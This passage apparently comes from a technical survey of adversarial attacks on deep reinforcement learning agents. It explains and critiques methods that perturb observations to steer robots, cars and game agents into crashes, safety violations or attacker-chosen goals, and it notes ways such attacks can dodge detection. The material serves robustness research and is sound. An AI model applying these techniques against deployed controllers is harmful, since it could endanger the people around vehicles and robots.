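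Detection may also come too late. One perturbation was enough to crash the car in TORCS. The antagonist needed five in HalfCheetah, which would take about 20 milliseconds if each step lasts 4 milliseconds, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues assume. A detector that needs several suspicious frames before it raises an alarm would give the victim no chance to react.

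## Attacks that steer the agent to a chosen state, trajectory or behaviour

An attacker may want a particular outcome rather than a low return. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, give the example of a robot that collects coins. An attacker can minimise the robot's return just by keeping it away from the coins, but to destroy the robot, the attacker has to make it walk into a bomb. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, imagine an attacker who takes control of where a self-driving vehicle goes, so that it delivers goods to the attacker's property instead of carrying them from a seaport to a sorting centre.

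A steering attacker can describe the outcome it wants with a reward of its own, $r^A$, and look for the reachable policy that earns the most of it:

$$\max_{\pi' \in \Pi_\epsilon(\pi)} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^A_t\Big].$$

With $r^A = -r$, the attacker seeks the victim's lowest return. With a reward of 1 in one target state and 0 everywhere else, the attacker tries to steer the victim to that state. An attacker who already has a policy for the victim to copy needs no reward, and can minimise the difference between that policy and the victim's perturbed policy. In each case the attack succeeds if the victim does what the attacker wanted, regardless of the victim's own return.

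The perturbation budget determines which outcomes an attacker can cause, and the worst outcomes don't always require the largest budget. In the game with the fork, an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can cause the worst result, −1, but not the middle one, 0.

### The enchanting attack

Lin and colleagues introduced the enchanting attack alongside their timed attack. The target is a picture of the game that the attacker wants to see $H$ steps later. The attacker plans as if it could choose the victim's actions itself, and then tries to induce the first action of the plan:

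1. Draw 2,000 random sequences of $H$ actions. For each one, a video model, trained on recordings of the game, predicts the picture it would lead to.
2. Rank the sequences by the $L_2$ distance between the predicted picture and the target.
3. Keep the best 400, and make the actions they contain more likely in the next draw. Do this for five rounds.
4. Take the first action of the best sequence, and use Carlini and Wagner's method to find a perturbation that makes the victim choose it.
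5. Let the victim act, and plan again from the new frame.

This repeated drawing and selecting is the cross-entropy method. With six actions, as in Pong, there are about $10^{31}$ sequences of 40 steps, and the attacker examines 10,000 of them before each move. Planning again after every move also protects against failed perturbations, because the next plan starts from wherever the victim went. The attacker needs the victim's network to compute the perturbations, but Lin and colleagues trained the video model without information about the victim.

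Lin and colleagues generated the targets at random to avoid picking convenient ones by hand. They let the victim play for a while, saved the game, took $H$ random actions and recorded the resulting picture as the target. Then they restored the saved game and ran the attack. They repeated this from ten points in the game, with $H$ ranging from 1 to 120 steps. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded in more than 70% of trials in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q\*bert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, which they attribute to several enemies in both games that move at random and made the video model less accurate.

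It is hard to tell from the 70% success rate how much control the attacker had. Lin and colleagues give no rate for an unattacked victim, which would sometimes end up close to the target anyway, especially when the target is only one or five steps ahead. Their test of success compares whole images, and a ball in the wrong place changes only a few pixels, so a miss could count as a success. If each of the ten starting points supplied one trial, 70% is seven successes out of ten. Random targets are also mostly harmless, and dangerous ones may be harder to reach. A trained victim avoids dangerous states, so it may strongly prefer other actions on the way there, and overturning a strong preference usually takes a larger perturbation.

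### How a plan goes wrong

The planner assumes that the victim will take any action the attacker asks for. With a limited budget, that requires a suitable false observation at every step of the path. If $a^*_t$ is the planned action in state $s_t$ and the victim takes its top-rated action, the condition is

$$\text{for every } t \text{ there is an } x' \in B_\epsilon(s_t) \text{ with } \arg\max_a \pi(a|x') = a^*_t.$$

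The attacker does not need to perturb steps where the victim would take the planned action anyway. But if every route to the target depends on a single action that the attacker cannot induce, the attack cannot reach the target.

A small failure rate adds up over a long path. If each perturbation works independently with a probability of 0.95, the chance that 40 in a row all work is 13%. With a probability of 0.99, it is 67%. Replanning after a failure helps if there is another way to reach the target. Ms. Pac-Man can often turn around after a wrong turn, but in Pong the attacker can't retrieve a ball that has already gone past the paddle.

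Errors in the predicted future also accumulate, because a model that predicts one frame at a time has to build later frames on its own earlier predictions. Suppose each prediction adds an error of up to $e$, and each further step multiplies the existing error by up to $\kappa$. After $H$ steps the error can be as large as

$$e\,(1 + \kappa + \kappa^2 + \dots + \kappa^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{\kappa^H - 1}{\kappa - 1}.$$

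With $e = 0.01$ and $\kappa = 1.1$, this is 0.16 after 10 steps and 4.4 after 40. Replanning discards the errors from steps already taken, but the attacker must still choose its first moves using the longest and least reliable predictions. If the enemies in Seaquest and Chopper Command really move at random, the attacker faced a further difficulty there, because repeating the same actions might not recreate the target picture even with a perfect model.

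### Training the attack through the victim

Tretschk and colleagues use neither a plan nor a video model. They put a second network, $g_\theta$, in front of a DQN victim. It receives the true frames $x$ and outputs a perturbation, and the victim sees $x + g_\theta(x)$. Together the two networks form one larger DQN, which Tretschk and colleagues train on the attacker's reward while keeping the victim's weights $\phi$ fixed:

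$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r^A_t + \gamma \max_a Q_\phi(x_{t+1} + g_{\theta'}(x_{t+1}), a) - Q_\phi(x_t + g_\theta(x_t), a_t)\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\theta'$ is an older copy of $\theta$ that keeps the training stable. The combined network can rank an action highest only if some allowed perturbation makes the victim do the same, so the attacker learns only behaviour it can induce in the victim. Training requires the victim's gradients and a copy of the game, but the attack itself requires only one pass through $g_\theta$ per frame.

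The test used Pong with a "centre reward" of 1 each time the ball hits the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen. An attacker that makes the victim miss the ball gets no reward for that shot, so it has to leave most of the victim's skill intact. Without an attack, eight victims accidentally hit the centre about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents trained from scratch for the centre reward.

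Tretschk and colleagues report $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, but their perturbation budget is larger than it looks because they limit the $L_2$ norm to $28{,}224\,\epsilon$, which is 2.8. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes every input by 0.017, or about four grey levels. They describe the perturbations as visible but not enough to bother a human player.

Tretschk and colleagues also tried choosing an action first and then forcing it, a method they adapted from earlier work by Behzadan and Munir. A separate DQN, trained on the centre reward, chose the action, and they used FGSM to try to make the victim take it. Against five victims they had trained themselves, FGSM produced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time, and the attack earned about as much centre reward as the separate DQN did. Against three victims published by OpenAI, FGSM produced the chosen action only 49% to 61% of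 the time and the attack earned much less, although the separate DQN still worked. At 61%, a run of ten chosen actions would succeed 0.7% of the time. OpenAI's victims had trained for longer and with fewer random actions, which Tretschk and colleagues suspect made them harder to manipulate. FGSM takes only one step, so a stronger search might have forced the chosen action more often.

### One mask for each action

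The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for every frame. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) computes its perturbations in advance. For each action, the attacker computes one mask that should make the victim take that action on any frame. During the game, an outside policy chooses an action based on the true frame, and the attacker adds the mask for that action. Pong has six actions, so an attack on it would need six masks. Kos and Song found that a perturbation can still work several frames later, which makes it more plausible that a constant mask could work throughout a game.

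Adding a stored mask takes almost no time, so the attack could keep up with a victim that acts in real time. The disadvantage is that the mask can't adapt to the frame. With the same budget, an attacker who searches frame by frame can force every action that a constant mask can, and possibly others. The attacker also needs a policy worth copying. (If it copies a policy trained to earn the lowest return, steering becomes a way of minimising the return.)

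Hussenot and colleagues attack in what they call the read-only setting, where the attacker can change what the agent perceives but not its internal representation of the game. If an Atari agent stores its last four frames, for example, the attacker can alter each new frame as it arrives but not the three already stored. Each perturbation therefore stays in the agent's memory for three more steps and may interfere with the next perturbation. The restriction also helps the attacker evade one kind of detection. Altered frames don't change once stored, so a program that compares the frames shared by successive observations would find no difference.

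Hussenot and colleagues found that, in Atari games, constant masks could make the victim consistently follow an outside policy as well as lower its score.

### Learning the behaviour from preferences

For many behaviours there is no policy to copy and no obvious reward, though a person would recognise the behaviour on sight. RAT learns a reward from comparisons. The attacker looks at two short clips, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, and picks the one that is closer to what it wants. A reward model adds up its predicted rewards over each clip to get totals $\hat R(\sigma^0)$ and $\hat R(\sigma^1)$, and training adjusts it so that it predicts the choices:

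$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^0)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^0)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}.$$

If the totals are 3 and 1, the model predicts that the attacker will prefer the first clip with a probability of 0.88.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains an "intention policy" $\pi_\theta$ on the learned reward. It controls the robot directly and sees the true states. At the same time, a third network learns perturbations $h$ that bring the victim's behaviour close to the intention policy:

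$$\min_h\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[w(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s)\big)\big].$$

The weights $w(s)$ are also learned, and should be large in the states that matter most for the attack. The attacker needs the victim's network, because the gradient of this loss passes through it, but doesn't need to know the reward the victim was trained on.

Bai and colleagues tested RAT on a simulated robot arm, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1. The victims could open and close windows, drawers and taps, and lock and unlock doors. The attacker tried to make the arm move the object to a place far from its proper target in one scenario, and to make the victim do the opposite of its task in the other, such as closing a window instead of opening it. For comparison, they gave PA-AD and SA-RL the true reward for the behaviour the attacker wanted. SA-RL uses reinforcement learning to train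 an attacker that outputs false observations directly. The success rates, averaged over the eight tasks, were as follows.

| Attack | Object moved elsewhere | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 1% |
| PA-AD with the true reward | 1% | 23% |
| SA-RL with the true reward | 63% | 24% |
| RAT with a learned reward | 85% | 91% |

SA-RL beat RAT on two of the sixteen combinations of task and scenario, but failed almost completely on several others. Bai and colleagues blame these failures on a mismatch between the states the attacked victim visits and those the wanted behaviour passes through. An attacker that learns by trial and error gets useful feedback only when it happens to make the victim do something close to the wanted behaviour, and a victim trained to open windows rarely starts to close one. RAT's intention policy can explore freely, and during training it takes over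 from the attacked victim at a random point in each episode. On four tasks, RAT succeeded 81% to 99% of the time. Without the intention policy it succeeded at most 22% of the time, and without the takeover 26% to 68%. Removing the learned weights lowered the success rate by at most 11 points, and raised it on one task. RAT also uses the victim's gradients, which SA-RL doesn't, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of the intention policy.

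In these experiments, a program, not a person, compared the clips. It used the true reward and always answered correctly. It supplied 9,000 comparisons per task in the first scenario and 1,000 to 7,000 in the second. With only 3,000 comparisons, success at opening a drawer in the first scenario fell from 97% to 66%. People would make mistakes, and might need to supply more comparisons.

A budget of 0.1 may be large here, although Bai and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible. The simulator measures positions in metres, so if the attacker changes the raw observations, it can shift the object's observed position by 10 centimetres in every direction. The tests of success allow errors of only 2 to 7 centimetres.

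Bai and colleagues also attacked two Decision Transformers, agents that choose actions with the kind of network used in language models. Under attack, a simulated cheetah ran backwards and a two-legged walker balanced on one foot. They show these behaviours in pictures but report no success rates for them.

### Steering a car into a collision

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an attacker to make cars crash while turning left across traffic. As in Wei and colleagues' timed attack, the attacker is rewarded for collisions and picks an acceleration, then uses gradient steps to search for a perturbation that induces it. Unlike the timed attack, it can perturb every step. It needs access to the victim's network. Because the attacker learns from what happens to the car, it can set up a crash several steps in advance and learns to avoid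 relying on accelerations it can't induce.

The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision. Two of the victims, SAC-Lag and FNI, were trained with safety measures but not to resist perturbations. SAC and TD3 are standard algorithms for continuous actions.

| Victim | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.03$ | $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 58.7% | 96.5% | 99.0% |
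| SAC | 0% | 0.6% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
| SAC-Lag | 0% | 1.4% | 83.3% | 92.3% |
| FNI | 0% | 9.6% | 49.8% | 93.0% |
| TD3 | 22.3% | 34.4% | 45.3% | 76.5% |

The TD3 driver shows why an attack's success has to be measured against the attacker's aim. The attack was meant to cause collisions, but at $\epsilon = 0.03$ the driver crashed in fewer than half of episodes, even though it completed the turn in only 3.4%. In the rest it neither crashed nor reached its lane, and its average speed fell from 13.0 to 8.2 metres per second.

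Fan, Wei and colleagues argue that small changes in acceleration build up until the car is in a position where it can't avoid a crash. In one episode they examined step by step, the perturbations changed the drivers' actions from early on, and the collisions happened between about steps 15 and 20. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the last few perturbations might have been enough to cause the collisions on their own.

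### Steering without the victim's network

The gradient-based attacks above would be hard to carry out without the victim's weights, but an attacker can still learn by trial and error if it can practise on the victim. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an attacker this way to change the victim's actions rather than its observations. The attacker needs a working copy of the victim and the environment. In two simulated navigation tasks, each episode had one goal for the victim and another for the attacker. The attacker received a reward for bringing the robot closer to its own goal and a penalty if the robot reached the victim's goal.

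An attacker that saw only the victim's actions and the distance to the attacker's goal brought a simple robot to that goal about 11 times per 1,000 steps, while the robot reached its own goal less than once. A car that was harder to control reached the attacker's goal about 5 times and its own about 4 times. An attacker that also saw the victim's observations did much worse, bringing the robot to the attacker's goal about 6 times and the car 1.4 times. This attacker could have ignored the extra information, so the difference must come from training, which failed more often with the longer input.

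Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues expect an agent to be harder to steer by perturbing its actions than by perturbing its observations. An agent that sees the true state corrects its course at the next step, whereas one with falsified observations doesn't.

The behaviour imitation attack (BIA) of Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026) perturbs the victim's observations. According to *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), BIA learns its perturbations from demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants. It uses no gradients from the victim, but the victim has to take part in the training, which is a serious obstacle if the only copy is already deployed, for example in a factory.

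Fan, Jiang and colleagues remove this requirement too. Their victims are controllers trained to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low, and the attacker wants them to violate the safety rules without knowing what the rules are. It has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, and an environment in which it can train its own agent on the same task. From these it builds three models:

- A score $\hat c$, trained to be −1 for states in the recordings and +1 for states that the attacker's own agent visits.
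- A substitute policy $\hat\pi$, which is that same agent. It learns to earn the task reward while avoiding high scores, and the score is then updated against its new behaviour.
- A model $f$ that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

During the attack, 25 gradient steps look for the perturbation $\delta$ that leads the substitute to the state with the highest score:

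$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \hat c\Big(f\big(o_t, \hat\pi(o_t + \delta)\big)\Big).$$

The attacker then shows $o_t + \delta$ to the real victim and relies on it to react like the substitute. As in Zhang and colleagues' corrected objective, the prediction uses the true observation, and the false one affects only the action. The attack predicts only one step ahead, so prediction errors don't accumulate, but it can't plan a longer route to a dangerous state.

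The table gives the average number of unsafe steps per episode at the largest budget reported for each task. Episodes last up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. In the other tasks, a simulated car or drone must stay within boundaries, and in the two Run tasks it must also stay below a speed limit.

| Task | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.1 | 124.8 |
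| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.1 | 256.6 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.0 | 256.1 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.0 | 11.9 |

The attack caused more violations than random perturbations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of those, it also caused more violations than two attacks that could use the victim's own value networks. The victim's return would have given little warning of these violations, since in MetaDrive it fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. In DroneRun, the victim broke the rules on 256 of 300 steps and still earned about 85% of its usual return.

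A count of unsafe steps can also mislead. With larger budgets in DroneCircle, 94% of episodes ended early, so the agent took fewer steps and the number of unsafe ones fell, even though their share kept rising.

The score $\hat c$ measures how much a state looks like one the attacker's agent visits rather than one from the recordings, which may differ from how dangerous the state is. The score does carry information about danger, because when Fan, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the labels before training it, the attack did only 22% to 71% as much damage, in a test that used the real victim's gradients. Across 11 pairs of controllers, recordings of another safe controller for the same task worked about as well as the victim's own, with a median damage ratio of 1.03. In CarRun, learning the score from the victims' own recordings failed, but the attack worked with recordings from another controller.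 Keeping a controller's own recordings secret therefore gives little protection if someone else has published similar ones.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues also tried the attack on a small physical robot driving around an indoor track. The attacker changed, by up to 0.1 each, the 130 numbers that the robot's controller receives after another network compresses the camera image. The attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, half the time within 93 steps. Two attacks that used the same substitute but only tried to change the robot's actions as much as possible succeeded in 10 of 25 runs together. The robot never left the track in 5 runs with random perturbations or 20 without an attack. The attacker had to break into the robot's software, and the experiment didn't test whether someone could produce the same changes by putting something in front of the camera.

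## Attacks that plan for the lowest total reward

A steering attacker that wants to minimize the victim's return can use $r^A = -r$ as its reward and learn by trial and error which trajectory is worst for the victim. Finding the strongest attack on a fixed victim is therefore a reinforcement learning problem.

### The victim as part of the environment

Because the victim's network stays fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as one more mechanism that helps turn the current state into the next. In each state $s$, the attacker picks a false observation $x$ from $B(s)$ and receives the negative of the victim's reward. In their 2020 paper on state-adversarial decision processes, Zhang and colleagues proved that this is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker's actions are the false observations. Its transition probabilities combine the victim and the environment:

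$$\hat p(s'|s,x) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

A large penalty for any observation outside $B(s)$ keeps the attacker within the budget. The best policy in this process is the strongest possible attack on the victim.

An ordinary decision process has, under mild conditions, an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The strongest attacker therefore needs no memory, provided that the victim has none either. If $W(s)$ is the lowest value the attacker can force from state $s$, then

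$$W(s) = \min_{x \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|x) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma W(s')\big].$$

This differs from the pessimistic objective of a worst-action attack only in having $W$ instead of $V^\pi$ on the right-hand side, and $W$ includes the effect of the rest of the attack. In the game with the fork, $W$ is −1 at the fork if the budget is at least 0.10. On the first square, moving right is then worth −1 and moving down is worth 0, so the attacker lets the victim move right.

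Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, demonstrate the idea in a grid world with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The attacker can show the victim any of the four squares next to its true position. Without an attack the victim reaches the target, but under the strongest attack it repeatedly walks into a trap. (They give its reward as minus infinity, which must be the undiscounted total, because with their discount factor of 0.9 the loss can't exceed 10.) The attack works because the right move on one square can be disastrous on the next. It doesn't depend on a neural network's sensitivity to tiny changes, since the victim stores its policy in a table.

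### SA-RL

In larger tasks the attacker doesn't know the transition probabilities and can't list every state. Zhang and colleagues therefore train a neural network to attack, using PPO:

1. The attacker's network reads the true state $s$ and draws a perturbation $\Delta$.
2. The attacker clips $s + \Delta$ to the budget and shows the result to the victim.
3. The victim acts, and the attacker records the negative of the victim's reward.
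4. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts the network so that perturbations followed by low victim returns become more likely.

They call this the "optimal" attack, in quotation marks because a network trained this way may not find the true optimum. Others call it SA-RL. It needs neither the victim's gradients nor its weights, but it does need the true states, the rewards and extensive training against the victim.

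Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on PPO agents in MuJoCo, with $L_\infty$ budgets and 50 episodes per result. Ant is a four-legged robot with 111 inputs.

| Task | $\epsilon$ | No attack | MaxDiff | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3167 | 1410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4472 | 2869 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5687 | 1759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7117 | 1836 | 489 | −660 |

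On Ant and HalfCheetah, Robust Sarsa nearly stopped the robots, while SA-RL made them run backwards. A stopped robot earns a total reward close to zero. To push the total far below zero, the attacker has to keep the robot moving the wrong way for much of the episode, which takes a long series of coordinated actions. An attack that scores each action by the reward an undisturbed victim would earn afterwards does not plan for such a series.

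Each SA-RL figure is the lowest return from 100 to 200 attackers trained with different settings, and each Robust Sarsa figure is the lowest from 30 value functions. Some of SA-RL's lead may come from its larger number of attempts, especially on Walker2d, where the two results are close and the return varied a lot between episodes.

The decision process defines the strongest attack correctly, but PPO rarely finds it, so a single training run often produces a weak attack. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL on Walker2d with 216 combinations of settings. Only one brought the average return down to between 1000 and 2000. Most left it between 4000 and 4500, about what the victim earned without an attack.

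Zhang and colleagues also attacked PPO agents with an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next. These agents respond to earlier false observations as well as the current one, so their memory becomes part of the attacker's state. The attacker also used an LSTM but had no direct access to the victim's memory. On Walker2d, their attack lowered the return from 2785 to 1523, while Robust Sarsa lowered it to 1259.

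### Why SA-RL struggles with images

Against an Atari agent, each of the attacker's actions is a list of 28,224 numbers. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning has to try different actions to find out which ones lead to more reward, but a random perturbation of that many inputs barely moves along the gradient that would change the victim's choice. At a small $\epsilon$, almost everything the untrained attacker tries leaves the victim's moves unchanged, so it learns very little from the victim's return about which perturbations are better.

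Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL for 5 million frames against each DQN victim and 10 million against each A2C victim. SA-RL lowered the DQN's score from 21 to 20 in Pong and left it at 34 in Freeway. MinBest, which takes one gradient step per observation and needs no training, did more damage to all 13 Atari victims. Longer training might have helped SA-RL, but the comparison shows how much weaker an attack can be when it ignores the victim's gradients.

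Sun and colleagues describe an attack by Russo and Proutiere that gets around the problem by extracting a small set of features from the pixels and learning to attack those. But someone has to know which features matter in each game.

### PA-AD

Sun and colleagues also use a learned attack, but theirs learns how to change the victim's behaviour instead of how to change pixels. The attack, PA-AD, has two components. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's action probabilities should change. The actor, an optimisation routine that needs no training, uses the victim's gradients to find a false observation that produces the change.

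Against a victim that draws its actions at random, the director outputs a direction $d$ with one number between −1 and 1 for each action. The numbers add up to zero, because any probability one action gains must come from the others. The actor then solves

$$g(d,s) = \arg\max_{x \in B(s)} \lVert \pi(\cdot|x) - \pi(\cdot|s) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(\cdot|x) - \pi(\cdot|s) \text{ pointing along } d.$$

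It looks for the allowed observation that moves the victim's policy as far as possible in the chosen direction. The director faces a decision process with the same states as the game, the negated reward, and the transition probabilities

$$\hat p(s'|s,d) = \sum_a \pi\big(a|g(d,s)\big)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

In an Atari game the director outputs at most 18 numbers, where SA-RL outputs 28,224.

Suppose the victim's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the director asks to move probability from the first action to the third, so $d = (-1, 0, 1)$. Three false observations are available:

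| Observation | Probabilities | Distance moved | Along $d$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.14 | Yes |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.42 | Yes |
| C | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.57 | No |

The actor chooses B. C moves the policy further but gives the probability to the wrong action.

A real network rarely offers an observation that moves the policy along $d$ exactly, and the constraint is difficult to optimise in any case. In practice, the actor maximises a sum of two terms:

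$$\lVert \pi(\cdot|x) - \pi(\cdot|s) \rVert + \lambda \cos\big(\pi(\cdot|x) - \pi(\cdot|s),\, d\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the change points along $d$ and 0 when it is at right angles to $d$. In the example, $\lambda = 1$ gives B a total of 1.42 and C a total of 1.07, so the actor still picks B. Below about $\lambda = 0.28$, the actor picks C, which is not the change the director specified. Sun and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$. When they varied $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 in Pong, the victim's score stayed between −18 and −20, so the exact value seems to matter little there.

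A victim that always takes its top-rated action is simpler to handle. The director names an action $\hat a$, and the actor tries to give that action the largest possible lead over its strongest rival:

$$g_D(\hat a,s) = \arg\max_{x \in B(s)} \Big[\pi(\hat a|x) - \max_{a \ne \hat a} \pi(a|x)\Big].$$

If the lead is positive, the victim takes $\hat a$. If no allowed observation makes it positive, the victim takes a different action, and the director learns from what happens next. With continuous actions, such as joint forces, the actor minimises the distance between the victim's action and the one the director chose.

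Against ordinary Atari victims, the actor takes a single FGSM step.

### Why the actor pushes as far as it can

The director chooses a direction but not a distance. This would be a serious limitation if the strongest attack sometimes changed the victim's probabilities by less than the budget allows. A reachable policy is on what Sun and colleagues call the outermost boundary if, in every state, no other reachable policy lies further from the victim's own policy in the same direction. Their Theorem 4 proves that this boundary always contains a strongest attack, so the attacker never needs to make a smaller change than the budget allows.

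Suppose a strongest attack is not on the boundary. Then in some state $s$ the attacker could push the victim's probabilities further in the same direction. Consider three policies that are identical in every other state:

1. In $s$, the first uses the victim's undisturbed probabilities.
2. The second uses the probabilities produced by the strongest attack.
3. The third goes further in the same direction.

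The attacker can reach all three policies because it chooses the false observation for each state separately. Dadashi and colleagues showed in 2019 that when a policy changes along a straight line in only one state, its value rises throughout, falls throughout or stays the same. No reachable policy has a lower value than the second, so the value can't rise from the first policy to the second. It therefore can't rise from the second to the third either, so the third does at least as much damage as the second. Repeating the argument in other states leads to a strongest attack on the boundary.

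An attack that plans for the lowest total reward can leave the victim undisturbed when every change within reach would help it, as on the first square of the game with the fork. The director can then choose the action the victim already prefers. If the victim has a stochastic policy, the director can choose a direction that no allowed observation produces, and an actor that obeys the exact constraint then shows the true observation.

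The boundary result implies Theorem 7, which states that an optimal director and an exact actor together produce a strongest attack for any decision process, victim and $\epsilon$. In each state, the director can choose the direction from the victim's policy to a strongest attack on the boundary. The actor then moves as far as it can in that direction, which takes it to that attack.

SA-RL has the same guarantee, so the theorem doesn't establish which attack does better after a given amount of training. PA-AD also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions in practice, because its actor takes only one gradient step and its director may not reach the optimum. Sun and colleagues argue that using an approximate actor weakens the attack less than having to learn in an enormous space, and their Atari results support this.

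PA-AD can have an advantage even when observations are small. In cart-pole, both attacks reached the same result, but PA-AD reached it sooner. In mountain car, where the lowest possible return is −200, SA-RL lowered the victim's return to −128 and PA-AD lowered it to −199.45 after the same number of training steps. A mountain-car observation has only two numbers, so the size of SA-RL's output can't explain the gap. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the game's sparse rewards, which make exploration difficult, and to the actor, which rules out weak perturbations from the start. An untrained director does about as much damage as MaxDiff because the actor pushes the policy a long way in whatever direction it receives, while an untrained SA-RL attacker only adds noise.

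On the MuJoCo agents, PA-AD lowered Ant's return to −2580, while SA-RL lowered it to −872. SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah, where it lowered the return to −660 and PA-AD lowered it to −356, although both attacks have an optimal formulation and used the same budget.

### The two-stage attack

Qiaoben and colleagues separate planning from deception more completely. They first look for the behavior that would earn the victim the lowest total reward, then for perturbations that make the victim behave that way.

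In the first stage, they train a new agent in the same environment with the reward negated. This deceptive policy, $\pi^-$, sees the true states and controls the actions itself. In the second stage, the attacker looks for the observation that makes the victim's probabilities most like those of the deceptive policy:

$$\min_{x \in B(s)} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^-(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The deceptive policy always receives the true state, and only the victim receives $x$. The second stage is an ordinary targeted attack on one observation at a time, and ten steps of PGD solve it approximately. For the $L_2$ budgets in the Atari experiments, each step moves the observation against the gradient, scaled to a fixed length:

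$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \epsilon'\sqrt{n}\,\frac{\nabla_x \mathrm{KL}}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathrm{KL} \rVert_2},$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\epsilon'$ sets the step size. Qiaoben and colleagues also include the entropy of the victim's perturbed policy in the loss, to make that policy smoother.

The method rests on what they call the optimistic assumption:

$$Q^{\pi_h}(s,a) \approx Q^{\pi^-}(s,a).$$

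The attacker assumes the rest of the attack will go almost perfectly, so the victim will earn about as little reward as the deceptive policy would. If this assumption holds exactly, the best move to induce now is the one the deceptive policy would make. In Pong, where an attack can make a winning agent lose every point, this assumption is much more accurate than the pessimistic one behind MinQ and Robust Sarsa.

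It also solves the game with the fork when the budget is at least 0.10. The deceptive policy moves right and then makes the wrong choice. The victim already moves right, so the attacker changes only the second move.

The attack came close to the lowest possible score in several Atari games. Against DQN agents, it lowered the average score from 509 to 0 in Space Invaders, from 2251.5 to 6.6 in BeamRider, and from 9402.1 to 13.8 in Q\*bert. With a single FGSM step instead of PGD, the average was 47 in Space Invaders and 308 in BeamRider. A better search should help, because matching a set of probabilities takes more precision than lowering one of them. However, FGSM did more damage than PGD against an A2C agent in Q\*bert. Each average covers only five episodes.

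On Walker2d with $\epsilon = 0.15$, the two-stage attack lowered the return to −29.9, and the robot moved slightly backwards. Qiaoben and colleagues trained five deceptive policies for each task and reported the one with the median result, which is a stricter test than reporting the best of 100 to 200 attackers.

A weakness of this two-stage approach is that the deceptive policy learns what to do only in the states it visits when it has full control. If the attacker can force only some of the policy's chosen actions, the victim may reach states the policy rarely or never visited in training, where the policy's choices may not be harmful.

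### When the target is out of reach

The deceptive policy is the same for every $\epsilon$, because the first stage involves neither the victim nor the budget. PA-AD, by contrast, trains its director against the victim under the budget. If the attacker can't make the victim take an action, the director observes what the victim does instead and can learn to account for it.

A modified version of the game with the fork shows when this matters. The attacker now needs a budget of 0.03 to flip the victim's first decision and 0.10 to flip the second. Moving down on the first square still ends the game with a reward of 0, and the victim still earns +1 at the fork unless the attacker makes it choose the option worth −1. The table compares perfectly trained versions of the attacks.

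| Budget | Worst-action attack at every step | Two-stage attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| From 0.03 to just under 0.10 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.10 or more | 0 | −1 | −1 |

With the middle budget, the two-stage attacker lets the victim move right, because the deceptive policy would do the same. At the fork it tries to induce the wrong choice and fails, so the victim collects the full reward. The worst-action attack does better because it assumes that it will have no influence later, which is true here. PA-AD's director learns through training that it cannot change the victim's choice at the fork, so it makes the victim move down on the first square.

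With the larger budget, the two-stage attack and PA-AD both reach −1, while the worst-action attack stops too early. SA-RL also trains under the budget and would match PA-AD in every row if that training succeeded.

The example shows that the two-stage attack can be the weakest of the three at a moderate budget, but not how often this happens. A real game may have many routes to a low return, and an attacker who misses one often gets another. Qiaoben and colleagues' theory guarantees an advantage over other attacks only at a suitable noise level, where the victim can imitate the deceptive policy closely enough.

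### Perturbations that depend on earlier ones

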